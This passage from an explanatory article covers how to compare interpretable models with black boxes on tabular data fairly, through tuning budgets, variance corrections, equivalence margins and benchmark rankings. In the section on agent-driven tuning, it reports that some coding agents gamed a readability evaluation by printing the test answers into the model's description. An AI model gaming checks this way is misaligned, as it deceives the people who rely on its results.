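| EBM | 0.789 | 0.793 | 0.792 | 20 |
| Boosted trees | 0.780 | 0.796 | 0.797 | 900 |

Someone who tuned the EBM for 50 trials and left the boosted trees at their defaults would report a lead of 0.013 for the EBM. With 50 trials each, the EBM is 0.003 behind. The default column also shows how much each model depends on tuning, which matters to a bank that has nobody to tune models, and it shows where the tuned setting is worse than the default.

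The time limit has to be enforced. Zhang and Zhao recommend stopping each program from outside, giving it its own processors, and reporting the seconds used and the number of candidates tried. They also warn against combining results from different days. When they repeated part of their experiment on a busier machine, an unchanged AutoGluon did worse on 88 of 131 datasets. Each RiskSLIM or GOSDT trial is itself a long search, so if the time limit cuts one short, the team should report the remaining optimality gap.

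The team also has to decide which settings the search may try. Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, argue that the search range is part of the method and that the method's designers should supply it. If two methods perform equally well at their best settings, but one works well almost anywhere in its range and the other only in a narrow part, the first is more useful to someone with a small tuning budget. On nine tasks, they found that the optimizer Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most reliable choice, even with large budgets. They measured budgets in trials, and their conclusions held when they used time instead.

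The range of hyperparameters searched can decide which method looks better, a problem that *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (2021) calls "hyperparameter deception". In one case study in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022), for example, either Adam or an older optimizer looked better depending on the learning rate. Copying one method's settings to another can put the second method at a disadvantage, as *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) points out. The same survey lists nine things that researchers should tune before claiming to beat AdamW. A comparison of readable models needs a similar list for each model family, agreed with that family's designers before anybody picks the datasets. For an EBM, the list would include the learning rate, the number of smoothing rounds and the number of feature pairs. The limit on a model's size should be fixed before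 the search, so if loan officers can handle a scorecard with eight lines, the search should not include scorecards with twelve.

Who does the tuning also matters. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews research on a technique that creates artificial cases of rare outcomes. Of 69 studies that proposed a new method, 68 reported it as the best overall. The exception was the only study with a protocol registered in advance, though a single study can't show that registration made the difference. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) gives the obvious explanation that inventors spend most of their energy on their own method. It calls for comparisons by people who aren't introducing a new method.

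According to *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021), neutral researchers should be equally experienced with all the methods. Few people are equally good at fitting scorecards and deep networks, so it may be more practical to use an adversarial design, in which each camp tunes its own models with the same budget and a third party keeps the test set. If the camps can't agree on a study design, each could choose one. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022) proposes testing each method under the design that its rival's inventors chose. If a method wins only under its own inventors' design, that design probably helped it win. Another option is a permanent shared benchmark with stored results, which *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) recommends for simulation studies. The inventors of a new method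 then wouldn't also design its test or rerun its competitors.

Finally, readers need enough detail to check all this. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a 32-item checklist agreed on by 19 researchers from several fields. Researchers who follow it report the exact data and code, the computers used, every model they trained, why they chose those types of model, and how they evaluated them. It also covers leaks between training and test data, uncertainty and the limits of the findings. The checklist is meant for scientists who use a model's performance as evidence for a claim about the world, so a team comparing methods should also publish the search ranges, the validation score of every trial, the time actually used, and the experience of whoever tuned each model. With the individual scores, readers can draw the best-of-n curves themselves. Dodge and colleagues (2019) checked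 50 papers from a 2018 conference on language processing and found that such reporting was rare, with no paper including everything they recommend.

### Letting AI agents do the tuning

Methods are neglected partly because expert time is expensive, and AI agents may make the same work cheap. In the experiments by Sergazinov and colleagues, an agent wrote the new components for about $10 per model without seeing the data, and an ordinary search algorithm then chose among them for each dataset. With the same number of trials as before, boosted trees improved by 0.8% on average and neural networks by 0.5%. The researchers also let an agent edit a network directly on four datasets, testing each change as it went. This cost $20 to $50 per dataset and worked slightly worse than an ordinary search.

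None of the five models was interpretable, but the same procedure should work for an EBM or a scorecard. The agent would again cost little, although computing for the trials would cost extra. But the agent's ideas come largely from published research, so it may help a neural network more than a method few people have studied.

In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents invent readable models for predicting numerical outcomes. The agents produced 467 models over nine runs. The researchers ranked these and 16 existing models on 65 datasets, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1. To measure readability, they gave a language model only the printed description of each fitted model and asked it questions, such as what the fitted model would predict for a given input. TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, had a rank of 0.16, and the language model answered 17% of the questions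 about it correctly. HingeEBM, one of the new models, had a rank of 0.19, with 71% answered correctly. Repeating the runs that used one of the two agents would cost about $300 in subscriptions.

The comparison wasn't fair by the standards above. The existing models mostly ran with their default settings, while each agent run tried 42 to 103 designs, and picking the best of so many tends to overstate how good it is (the winner's curse). Singh and colleagues also tested the 103 models from one run on 16 new datasets and new questions. Some still offered better combinations of accuracy and readability than the existing models, so the result wasn't all luck. The new questions also revealed that some agents had cheated by printing the answers to the test questions in the model's description.

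Readability is a bigger problem. HingeEBM prints a simple equation with one slope per input but uses a more complicated formula to make its predictions. The equation is therefore a post-hoc explanation, and a loan officer who followed it would sometimes get an answer different from the model's. The researchers also didn't test any of the models on people. A fairer experiment would give the same agent the same budget for a readable model family and a black box, require the printed form to reproduce every prediction, and have future users try to read the result.

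## Judging whether a difference in scores is real and matters

Even after equal tuning, the bank's scorecard and its black box will almost never score exactly the same. Suppose the black box leads by 0.008 in AUC. Before giving up the scorecard, the bank needs to know whether the lead would appear again with other loans and what it is worth.

### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what the bank does with the model's output. If staff use it only to decide which applications to examine first, only the order matters, so AUC is suitable. If the bank sets interest rates from the predicted risks, the predictions must also be well calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the borrowers with a predicted risk of 10% default. Log loss, the average loss that logistic regression minimises, gets worse if either the ordering or the calibration is bad. If the model approves or refuses applications,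 the bank should count the wrong decisions and weight each by its cost.

These measures can disagree, as in this invented example with five borrowers:

| Borrower | Outcome | Risk from model A | Risk from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defaulted | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | Defaulted | 8% | 40% |
| 3 | Repaid | 5% | 60% |
| 4 | Repaid | 2% | 30% |
| 5 | Repaid | 1% | 10% |
| **AUC** (higher is better) | | 1.00 | 0.83 |
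| **Log loss** (lower is better) | | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| **Cost of wrong decisions** | | $10,000 | $2,000 |

Model A ranks the borrowers perfectly, but the risks it predicts are far too low. The costs are based on a loss of $5,000 for each defaulter the bank approves and $1,000 for each borrower it refuses who would have repaid. The bank should therefore refuse anyone whose predicted risk of default, p, is above 1/6, because p × 5,000 is then more than (1 − p) × 1,000. With model A it approves everybody, including both defaulters, whereas with model B it refuses the first four borrowers, two of them wrongly.

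The bank could easily fix model A by using validation data to raise its predicted risks without changing their order. This kind of adjustment would not correct model B's ordering. A team that compares log loss or costs should therefore either recalibrate both models first or recalibrate neither.

Accuracy treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad, which is rarely true. Yet Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, reviewed five years of papers from a leading machine-learning conference and found that each year between 58% and 80% of the papers that compared models reported only accuracy.

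### Variation between runs

The same method's score changes when researchers repeat an experiment, partly because a network starts from random connection strengths. These depend on the seed, a number that initializes the computer's random number generator. The score also depends on how the data is divided into training and test sets, and on luck in the search for settings.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much sources of randomness change neural networks' scores on five tasks involving images, text and proteins. They varied one source at a time, with 200 training runs for most sources. Redrawing the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, and repeating the hyperparameter search caused about as much as changing the initial weights. The noise was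 of the same order of magnitude as the improvements that new methods typically reported over the previous best.

Researchers who repeat an experiment often change only the seed, so they miss the largest source of variation, which is how the data are split. If five runs share a split that happens to suit the network, all five scores are too high, and averaging them doesn't help. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend changing the split, the seed and the tuning search together. This takes a lot of computing, but they found that an imperfect design came closer to the ideal one when they randomised more sources of variation, while using 1/51 of the computing the ideal design needs.

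The data cause so much variation mainly because test sets are small. If a model classifies 90% of all loans correctly, its measured accuracy on n test loans has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1/n), or 0.67 percentage points for 2,000 loans. Testing both models on the same loans removes some of this noise from the difference between their scores.

### Overlapping training sets

Many teams use cross-validation to vary the split between training and test data. The bank cuts its 10,000 loans into ten folds of 1,000. It trains both models on nine folds, tests them on the tenth, and repeats this until every fold has been the test set once. Suppose the ten differences in AUC have a mean of 0.008 in the black box's favour and a standard deviation, s, of 0.010.

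If the ten differences were independent, the standard error of their mean would be 0.010/√10, or 0.0032. The 95% interval would extend 2.262 standard errors (the multiplier for ten values) either side of the mean, from 0.0008 to 0.0152. This excludes zero, so the black box would appear to be better.

But any two of the training sets share 8,000 of their 9,000 loans. A quirk in the shared loans pushes many of the differences in the same direction, so the ten values vary less than they would with ten fresh samples. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, propose a correction:

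variance of the mean difference = (1/k + n_test/n_train) × s²

Here k is the number of splits, and n_test and n_train are the numbers of test and training rows in each. The formula can be derived by assuming that each difference has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the mean is then σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k), but s² is on average only σ² × (1 − ρ). The ratio of the two is 1/k + ρ/(1 − ρ). Because ρ is hard to estimate, Nadeau and Bengio replace it with the share of the data used for testing, which is 0.1 here, and the last term becomes n_test/n_train.

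For the bank, the factor is 1/10 + 1/9, or 0.211, and the standard error rises to 0.0046. The corrected interval, −0.0024 to 0.0184, includes zero, so the black box's lead could be due to chance.

The bank can't solve this by splitting the same loans more times. With 100 random splits in the same proportions and the same s, the ordinary standard error would fall to 0.0010, but the corrected one would fall only to 0.0035, because n_test/n_train stays the same.

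Nadeau and Bengio tested their correction on 500 small samples from a letter-recognition dataset, using a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour method. They set the tests to raise a false alarm 10% of the time. The ordinary test raised false alarms much more often than that, while the corrected one stayed close to 10%. Their value for the correlation is a rough guess, so the corrected interval can be somewhat too wide or too narrow.

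This correction is for claims about methods, such as whether boosted trees would beat scorecards if the bank retrained both on other loans. To choose between two models it has already trained, the bank only needs an interval that accounts for which loans happened to be in the test set.

### Testing for equivalence

A result of "no significant difference" doesn't show that the scorecard and the black box are equally good, because the corrected interval also includes a lead of 0.018 for the black box. Smaller experiments usually have wider intervals, so collecting very little data would be the easiest way to find no significant difference. For this reason, *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) criticises claims that a new method is "on par" with an old one, especially when they rest on two or three runs.

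An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the models differ by at least a set amount, called the equivalence margin. The bank chooses this margin before the experiment as the largest loss of performance that it will treat as no loss, for example 0.01 in AUC. It can call the models equivalent only if the data rule out a difference that large in both directions, which takes two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) gives the same rule in terms of the 90% interval, which must lie entirely inside the margin.

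For the bank's ten folds, the multiplier for a 90% interval is 1.833, so the corrected interval runs from −0.0004 to 0.0164. This interval includes zero and extends past the margin of 0.01, so the data show neither that the models differ nor that they are equivalent within the margin. With this much noise, the mean difference would have had to be below 0.0016 to show equivalence.

The table applies the same margin to the bank's result and three invented ones.

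| 90% interval for the black box's lead | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0.012 to 0.020 | The black box is better by more than the margin |
| 0.002 to 0.008 | The black box is better, but by too little to matter |
| −0.004 to 0.006 | The models are equivalent, and either could be slightly better |
| −0.0004 to 0.0164 | Undecided |

The second row is common with large datasets. On a million test loans, even a lead of 0.001 can be statistically significant.

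The bank would not mind if the scorecard were better, so it could use a non-inferiority test, which checks only that the scorecard is not worse by the margin or more. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes such a test for a model that has practical advantages over its rival, including better interpretability. The bank's scorecard fails this test too, because the upper end of the interval is still 0.0164, which is above the margin.

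The choice of margin can decide the result. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) uses a margin of 0.005 in AUC to compare readable models with tabular foundation models. The study gives three reasons: 0.005 is too small to matter in this kind of screening, it is about a tenth of the leakage effect under study, and it is about as large as the variation between seeds. Only the first reason concerns patients. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the margin on a practical requirement rather than a round number. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses two percentage points of accuracy, which it calls the smallest margin its paired comparisons can show, and advises a smaller one where a wrong action is much worse than a review.

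Another option is to report the smallest margin the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For the bank this is about 0.0164, which readers can compare with the loss they would accept. But the bank can't set its margin at 0.017 after seeing this result and then claim to have passed the ordinary test. Margins chosen after seeing the data need special methods, which *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops.

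### Ranking methods across many datasets

One dataset can't show which method is better in general, so benchmarks use many. Average scores are hard to interpret, because an AUC of 0.75 may be excellent on one dataset and poor on another, and a huge gap on a single dataset can determine which method has the best average. Demšar recommends averaging each method's ranks instead, where the best method on a dataset gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on. The sample size in this comparison is the number of datasets, so 14 datasets with a million rows each give a sample size of 14.

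Demšar's example compares four versions of a decision-tree program on 14 datasets. Their average ranks are 3.14, 2.89, 2.00 and 1.96. The Friedman test checks whether average ranks are further apart than they would be by chance if all the methods were equally good, and here they are. The Nemenyi test then looks for the pairs that differ. Two methods differ significantly if the gap between their average ranks is at least

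critical difference = q × √(m(m + 1)/(6N))

where m is the number of methods, N is the number of datasets and q comes from a table. For four methods at the 5% level, q is 2.569, so the critical difference is 1.25. The largest gap is only 1.18. The researchers know that some of the methods differ but can't say which.

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, object that whether these tests find a difference between two methods depends on which other methods are in the comparison. In one of their examples, A scores 50% and B scores 80% on ten datasets, and the scores are reversed on ten more. Compared alone, A and B tie. They then add three other methods, all of which score between A and B on the first ten datasets and none of which do on the last ten. The average ranks of A and B now differ by 1.5, more than the critical difference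 of 1.4, so the test finds a significant difference between them although their scores haven't changed.

Researchers could benefit from this, deliberately or by accident. Suppose a team enters its new EBM, five slightly weaker versions of it, and one rival. When the new EBM beats the rival, the weaker versions often do too, which puts the rival six places behind, but when the rival wins, the new EBM finishes only one place behind.

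Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the results of the two methods being compared, with a stricter threshold when there are many pairs to test. The sign test counts each method's wins. The Wilcoxon test also takes into account the size of each win, by ranking the differences from smallest to largest and adding up the ranks for each method. In Demšar's example, the Wilcoxon test shows a significant difference between the original program and a version with a tuned leaf size, with rank sums of 12 and 93, but the Nemenyi test does not.

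*TabArena* uses the Friedman and Nemenyi tests to compare methods. Its top group of methods with no significant differences always includes at least one deep network and one boosted-tree model. Finding no significant difference doesn't establish that the methods are equally good. Billa and colleagues note that comparisons often lack rigorous statistical tests.

### Elo ratings and removable error

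*TabArena*'s main ranking uses Elo, a rating system from chess. Each dataset counts as a match between every pair of models, and the model with the better score wins. The gap between two ratings gives the higher-rated model's expected share of wins:

expected share = 1/(1 + 10^(−gap/400))

An Elo gap of 160 points means the higher-rated model wins about 72% of matches, and a gap of 400 means it wins 91%. Like a win rate, Elo ignores the size of each win, so a 160-point gap could come from typical AUC leads of 0.05 or from leads of 0.0005, which hardly any bank would notice. Elo scores are therefore hard to use without the underlying results.

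*TabArena* also reports what it calls improvability, the percentage of a model's error that would have to disappear for it to match the best model on that dataset:

removable error = (model's error − best model's error)/model's error × 100%

The researchers average each model's distance from the best score over all the datasets, so a lower average is better. evaluma's *Distance from the Best*, a tutorial for benchmarking software, compares this measure with Elo on six invented datasets. Specialist-X is 96% accurate on the first three datasets and 55% on the other three, and Specialist-Y is the reverse. Steady is 93% accurate on the first three and 80% on the others, while Sprinter is 90% accurate on the first three and 70% on the others.

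| Model | Average accuracy | Elo | Removable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 86.5% | 1092 | 61% |
| Sprinter | 80.0% | 908 | 73% |
| Specialist-X | 75.5% | 1000 | 46% |
| Specialist-Y | 75.5% | 1000 | 46% |

Steady ranks first on average accuracy and Elo, but the specialists rank first on removable error because each is the best model on half the datasets. A bank that can run only one model, and may get data of either kind, should probably prefer Steady.

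Elo also has the weakness that Benavoli and colleagues found in average ranks. Steady's 92-point lead over Specialist-X implies that Steady wins 63% of their matches, but it wins three of the six. The lead comes entirely from Steady's six wins against Sprinter.

Removable error can make tiny gaps look large when all the models are nearly perfect. If the best AUC is 0.999, a model with 0.998 has twice the error, so 50% of its error is removable. If the best is 0.800, a model with 0.790 has only 4.8% removable error, even though the gap is ten times as large. A fair report should therefore also include the raw differences for each dataset.

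### Putting a price on the gap

A lead of 0.008 in AUC means that the black box puts about 80 more pairs of borrowers in every 10,000 in the right order. The bank doesn't decide on pairs, though. It approves or refuses applicants at one cut-off, and two models with the same AUC can make different numbers of mistakes there. It should therefore apply its cut-off to both models on the test set and count the mistakes. With the earlier costs and some invented results for 10,000 applicants, the comparison might look like this:

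| | Scorecard | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters approved | 190 | 180 |
| Good borrowers refused | 1,240 | 1,200 |
| Wrong decisions | 1,430 | 1,380 |
| Cost | $2.19 million | $2.10 million |

The scorecard makes 50 more wrong decisions per 10,000 applicants and costs $90,000 more, or $9 per applicant. The bank also needs an interval for this cost gap. It can draw test loans at random, with repeats, until it has a new test set of the same size, then recalculate the gap. After it repeats this several thousand times, the middle 90% of the results gives a 90% interval, perhaps from −$20,000 to $200,000.

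Expressing the difference in dollars also helps the bank choose a less arbitrary margin. Suppose it estimated before the experiment that a readable model would save $120,000 per 10,000 applicants, because staff would settle disputes faster and catch more data-entry errors. That saving is the most it should be willing to lose through worse predictions. The interval for that loss extends beyond $120,000, so the bank can't claim to have shown the scorecard is good enough. But it still has to choose a model, and its best estimate is that the scorecard would leave it $30,000 better off.

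## Results on tabular data and why simple models often come close

Several teams have run the bank's comparison across dozens or hundreds of datasets. The teams that set out to test readable models mostly report that these models lose little or no accuracy. Yet on the TabArena leaderboard, which ranks models of every kind, the best EBM stood 58th out of 99 entries in autumn 2026. The two results are compatible, though the reason is not obvious.

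### Comparisons that set out to test readable models

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Kruschel and colleagues, 2026) compares seven kinds of GAM with seven common models on 20 datasets, ten with a yes-or-no outcome and ten with a numerical one. Two of the common models, linear or logistic regression and decision trees, are also readable. The other five are black boxes: random forests (averages of many trees), the boosted-tree programs XGBoost and CatBoost, an ordinary neural network, and TabNet, a deep network designed for tables. The team searched widely for good settings and used cross-validation, which took 68,500 runs, an average of about 245 for each pairing of model and dataset.

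They concluded that tabular data show no *strict* trade-off between performance and interpretability. A few good results for GAMs are enough to establish that, though GAMs could still perform slightly worse on average. The team also had a stake in the result, because one member, Mathias Kraus, helped develop IGANN, a GAM built from neural networks. Billa and colleagues report that, among the newer GAMs in this study, IGANN and the EBM had the best combinations of performance and interpretability.

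Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp and her colleagues used about 90 classification datasets and a stricter idea of readability. Their readable models were small sets of rules, small trees and simple linear models. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, the researchers put the limit of what people can follow at about seven rules. For each dataset they took the best black box and the best readable model. The measure in *The non-linear nature of the cost of comprehensibility* is

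relative cost = (black box's F1 − readable model's F1) / F1 of the better model

If the black box has an F1 of 0.80 and the readable model 0.76, the relative loss is 5%. On almost 70% of the datasets, a readable model could replace the black box without loss of accuracy. On most of the others the loss was small, but on a few it was very large.

This study does find a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, but it is concentrated in a minority of datasets, so an average would hide it. As a hypothetical example, if interpretable models lost no accuracy on 70 datasets, 2% on 20 and 15% on ten, the average loss would be only 1.9%, but a bank whose data were among the last ten would lose 15%.

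*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of public datasets. Suppose a complex model cuts the bank's wrong decisions from 20% to 10%. A simple model that achieves 90% of this improvement would get 11% of decisions wrong. Whether one extra mistake per hundred applicants matters depends on what a mistake costs.

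Billa and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, with 216 datasets and more than 700,000 training runs. They included no black-box models, so their results show which readable model to choose but not how it would perform against a boosted-tree model. They count 16 methods, nine for numerical outcomes and seven for yes-or-no outcomes, but four appear in both groups, leaving 12 distinct methods.

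On the 137 datasets with numerical outcomes, EBMs and symbolic regression led a clear ranking, and a dataset's characteristics reliably predicted which method would do better. The 79 classification datasets produced no stable ranking, and neither a dataset's size nor standard measures of its difficulty helped predict which method would do best. A team that needs a readable classifier therefore has to try several kinds. If it tests only logistic regression, it may blame readability for worse performance that a small tree or an EBM would have avoided.

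### Where readable models stand on TabArena

*TabArena* is the most thorough test of an EBM against strong black boxes. It runs each tunable model with its default configuration and 200 random ones, allowing up to an hour per configuration on each training set. Where possible, the organisers agreed the search ranges with the models' designers. The range for linear models came from an earlier benchmark. Several organisers helped develop RealMLP or TabPFN, two of the EBM's black-box rivals, but the EBM's search range came from its own developers.

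A tunable model can appear on the leaderboard in three versions: with default settings, with the best single setting, and as an ensemble, which is a weighted blend of several settings. When the leaderboard launched in 2025, CatBoost led among models with one tuned setting. Ensembling put two neural networks and LightGBM, another boosted-tree program, ahead of it. Foundation models have since overtaken them all. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) reproduce the full leaderboard from autumn 2026 in *TabAbax*, a report on their own foundation model. The table below shows seven of its 99 entries. The first three use default settings, and the others are tuned and ensembled.

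| Model | Type | Elo | Removable error, 38 classification datasets | Removable error, 13 regression datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1957 | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1859 | 9.2% | 2.8% |
| TabPFN-3 | Foundation model | 1626 | 14.0% | 4.9% |
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1476 | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1411 | 19.3% | 10.6% |
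| EBM | Readable, in principle | 1254 | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| Linear | Readable | 988 | 32.1% | 38.7% |

Across all 51 datasets, the EBM's removable error is 20.6% and LightGBM's is 17.1%. The EBM is 156 Elo points behind, so LightGBM should win about 71% of their matches. The 95% intervals around the two ratings don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance in which datasets the organisers chose.

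Suppose, for example, that the best of the 99 entries has an AUC of 0.800 on some loan data, and that every model has its average removable error for classification. Kumo-Tabular would score 0.788, LightGBM 0.752, the EBM 0.743 and the linear model 0.705. The EBM would be 0.009 behind LightGBM, just inside the bank's margin of 0.01, but 0.045 behind Kumo-Tabular. Real datasets vary a lot around these averages. The best of 99 scores is also partly due to luck, so the true gaps to the best entry are probably smaller.

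The EBM does worse on regression datasets, where the outcome is numerical and it trails LightGBM by 365 Elo points, than on classification datasets, where it trails by 114. If the best model's typical error on house prices were $20,000, LightGBM's would be about $22,400, the EBM's $23,900 and the linear model's $32,600. These figures are rough because there are only 13 regression datasets, and the interval around the EBM's regression rating extends almost 200 points below it.

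Tuning accounts for most of the EBM's deficit against LightGBM. With default settings the two are about level, at 1192 and 1184. Choosing the best of the 201 settings adds 184 points to LightGBM and only 29 to the EBM. A comparison without tuning would therefore show no trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. CatBoost, however, scores 1361 with default settings, more than the best EBM.

TabArena's EBMs are labeled "readable, in principle" because none of them is a single model. Even with default settings, TabArena trains each conventional model eight times on different parts of the training data and averages the predictions. The EBM in the table also combines models with different settings, which adds another 34 points. Such an average stays readable only if the software averages the log-odds and the combined model is small enough, and TabArena's rules don't limit its size. A bank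 that wants one EBM it can print and check would probably get a somewhat lower score. A single LightGBM model would score lower too, but a bank that has accepted a black box has no reason to use only one model.

### Foundation models and harder data

The black boxes that interpretable models have to match have improved quickly. In May 2026, the leaderboard in *TabPFN-3* (2026) showed the new model with an Elo of 1638 at default settings, level with a version of AutoGluon that spent four hours per dataset tuning and combining many models. In September, Prior Labs reported in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that the strongest version of the successor beat RealMLP on 96% of TabArena's train-test splits. Two weeks later, NVIDIA (2026) announced Kumo-Tabular, which now has the highest rating.

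TabPFN-3's rating hardly changed between May and the autumn, but its removable error rose from 8.1% to 11.7% because better models had become available for comparison. An EBM can likewise fall further behind the best available model even if its predictions stay exactly the same.

*Beyond IID* compares three foundation models with eight conventional models on BeyondArena, which adds time-based splits, grouped splits and tables with up to a million training rows. The foundation models used default settings, while each conventional model was tried with 25 random settings. Foundation models were clearly best on half of the 142 datasets, matched the best conventional model on another 20%, and clearly lost on the remaining 42.

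To find which dataset properties made foundation models lose, the researchers then predicted the best foundation model's rank jointly from a dataset's size, number of columns, column types and type of split. Only having more than 100,000 training rows and using a grouped split made a significant difference. In those conditions, tuned boosted trees and tuned networks such as RealMLP still won. If they had been tuned over 200 settings instead of 25, they might have won by more.

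Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 has narrowed this gap but not closed it. Tuned and ensembled networks still do best on grouped, time-based and large datasets, though TabPFN-3.5 matches them on grouped and time-based datasets with up to 100,000 rows. The comparison on grouped data is slightly uneven, because on some datasets Prior Labs gave its own models the column that identifies the group, which BeyondArena's procedure removes. Kumo-Tabular now leads BeyondArena in both classification and regression, but those overall ratings don't show how well it does on large or grouped data. A bank with a million past loans should therefore include a tuned network, boosted trees and a foundation model among its black boxes.

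In Cheng and colleagues' tables for BeyondArena, the linear model, which is the only interpretable entrant, has a removable error of 24.5% on the 44 regression datasets, compared with 7.9% for LightGBM. It does better on the 98 classification datasets, where a tuned and ensembled linear model has a higher rating (949) than a random forest with default settings (889), even though the forest combines many trees that can capture interactions between features.

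The linear model's results are also very uneven, which fits what Goethals and her colleagues found. Its average rank in classification is 29.4 out of 41, about the same as the tuned and ensembled random forest's 28.9. Its harmonic average rank, which gives much more weight to top places, is 16.6, compared with 22.0 for the forest. So the linear model comes near the top more often than the forest does, and must do worse elsewhere to have a similar average. Some classification problems seem to be close to linear, and a weighted sum is hard to beat on those.

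### The older contest between trees and networks

For several years, researchers working on tabular data mainly argued about whether boosted trees or neural networks predict better. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux argued in 2022 that tree-based models still outperformed neural networks on medium-sized datasets of around 10,000 rows. In 2023, McElfresh and colleagues compared 19 algorithms on 176 classification datasets. They found that the difference between trees and neural networks was often negligible, but that trees did better on large or irregular data, such as data with a few extreme values in a column.

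Later work has weakened both results. Only 12 of the 47 datasets used in the 2022 paper meet TabArena's standard. In *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) cite research in which the 2023 patterns disappeared under a better protocol. They searched TabArena's 51 datasets for new patterns, using hundreds of properties such as size, missing values and correlations between columns. None reliably explained whether trees or networks did better. They acknowledge that they may have missed a real pattern because they had so few datasets and so many properties.

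Boosted trees are black boxes, because a person can read one small tree but not the sum of several hundred. Their success is therefore not evidence for interpretable models, though people sometimes cite it that way. Even when XGBoost beats a deep network, an interpretable model such as a scorecard may do worse than both.

### How "no trade-off" and 58th place can both be right

Part of the answer is that Elo ignores the size of each win. Suppose a GAM loses to boosted trees by 0.003 in AUC on 71 datasets out of 100 and wins by 0.003 on the other 29. It would be about 156 Elo points behind, the same as the EBM's gap to LightGBM, but its average loss would be 0.0013. Judging by removable error, the EBM's actual average loss is larger.

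A study of 20 datasets can also miss a gap of this kind. Under a sign test, one model has to win on at least 15 of the 20 for the difference to be significant. If boosted trees really win 71% of the time, only about 46% of such studies would reach 15 wins, and the rest would find no significant difference, even with perfect tuning. Kruschel and colleagues' 68,500 runs make the score on each dataset more reliable but don't increase the number of datasets.

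Kruschel and colleagues also used a different set of black boxes from TabArena's, consisting of random forests, boosted trees and two older kinds of network. An EBM is not far behind models like these. The largest gaps on TabArena are between the EBM and foundation models, which Kruschel and colleagues did not test. Their conclusion is therefore better evidence about the black boxes many organisations use today than about the best ones now available.

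The datasets and the scoring differ too. Half of Kruschel and colleagues' datasets had numerical outcomes, compared with a quarter of TabArena's, and this alone should have made their comparison harder for GAMs. Goethals and her colleagues used only classification datasets, where readable models do better, and compared the best of several readable models with the best black box. That is a sensible way to find out how well a readable model can do on a dataset, but it favours readable models more than testing the same EBM on every dataset does. Ensembling also widens the gap for anyone who needs a readable result, because TabArena's black boxes can be ensembled freely and a printed EBM or scorecard mostly can't.

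The evidence suggests that a well-fitted GAM usually loses a little to tuned boosted trees on classification problems and more on regression problems. It often loses considerably more to the newest foundation models on small and medium-sized tables. On a minority of datasets, it loses by a large margin to any strong black box. No large comparison has yet compared scorecards, optimal trees and single EBMs, each limited to a readable size, with the foundation models of late 2026, so the losses for readable models remain uncertain.

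### Why a simple model often exists

It's still surprising that a short list of rules could match hundreds of trees on most of the datasets in one of these studies. The best-known explanation uses the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting but plausible accounts of the same crime. For a class of models F and a margin θ, the set contains every model that is almost as good as the best one in the class:

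Rashomon set = all models f in F with error(f) ≤ lowest error in F + θ

Rashomon ratio = size of the Rashomon set / size of F

Suppose a bank considers 100,000 decision trees, and the best misclassifies 20% of loans. If 400 of the trees misclassify at most 21%, the Rashomon set for a margin of one percentage point has 400 members, and the Rashomon ratio is 0.4%. For a class with infinitely many members, such as all linear models, the ratio is calculated from volumes instead of counts.

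Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, argue that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. In the simplest version of the argument, the simple models behave like a random draw from the whole class. If there are m of them and the ratio is r, the chance that all of them miss the set is about (1 − r)^m, so

chance that at least one simple model is in the set ≈ 1 − (1 − r)^m

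If 1,000 of the bank's 100,000 trees are short enough to read and the ratio is 0.4%, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the readable trees is nearly as good as the best tree. If only ten of the 100,000 trees were nearly as good as the best, the ratio would be 0.01% and the chance about 10%.

The obvious weakness is that simple models aren't a random sample of all models. In the earlier example, a borrower defaults if they are self-employed or have a long loan, but not both. Thousands of large decision trees might predict this perfectly, but no scorecard that adds points for single columns can.

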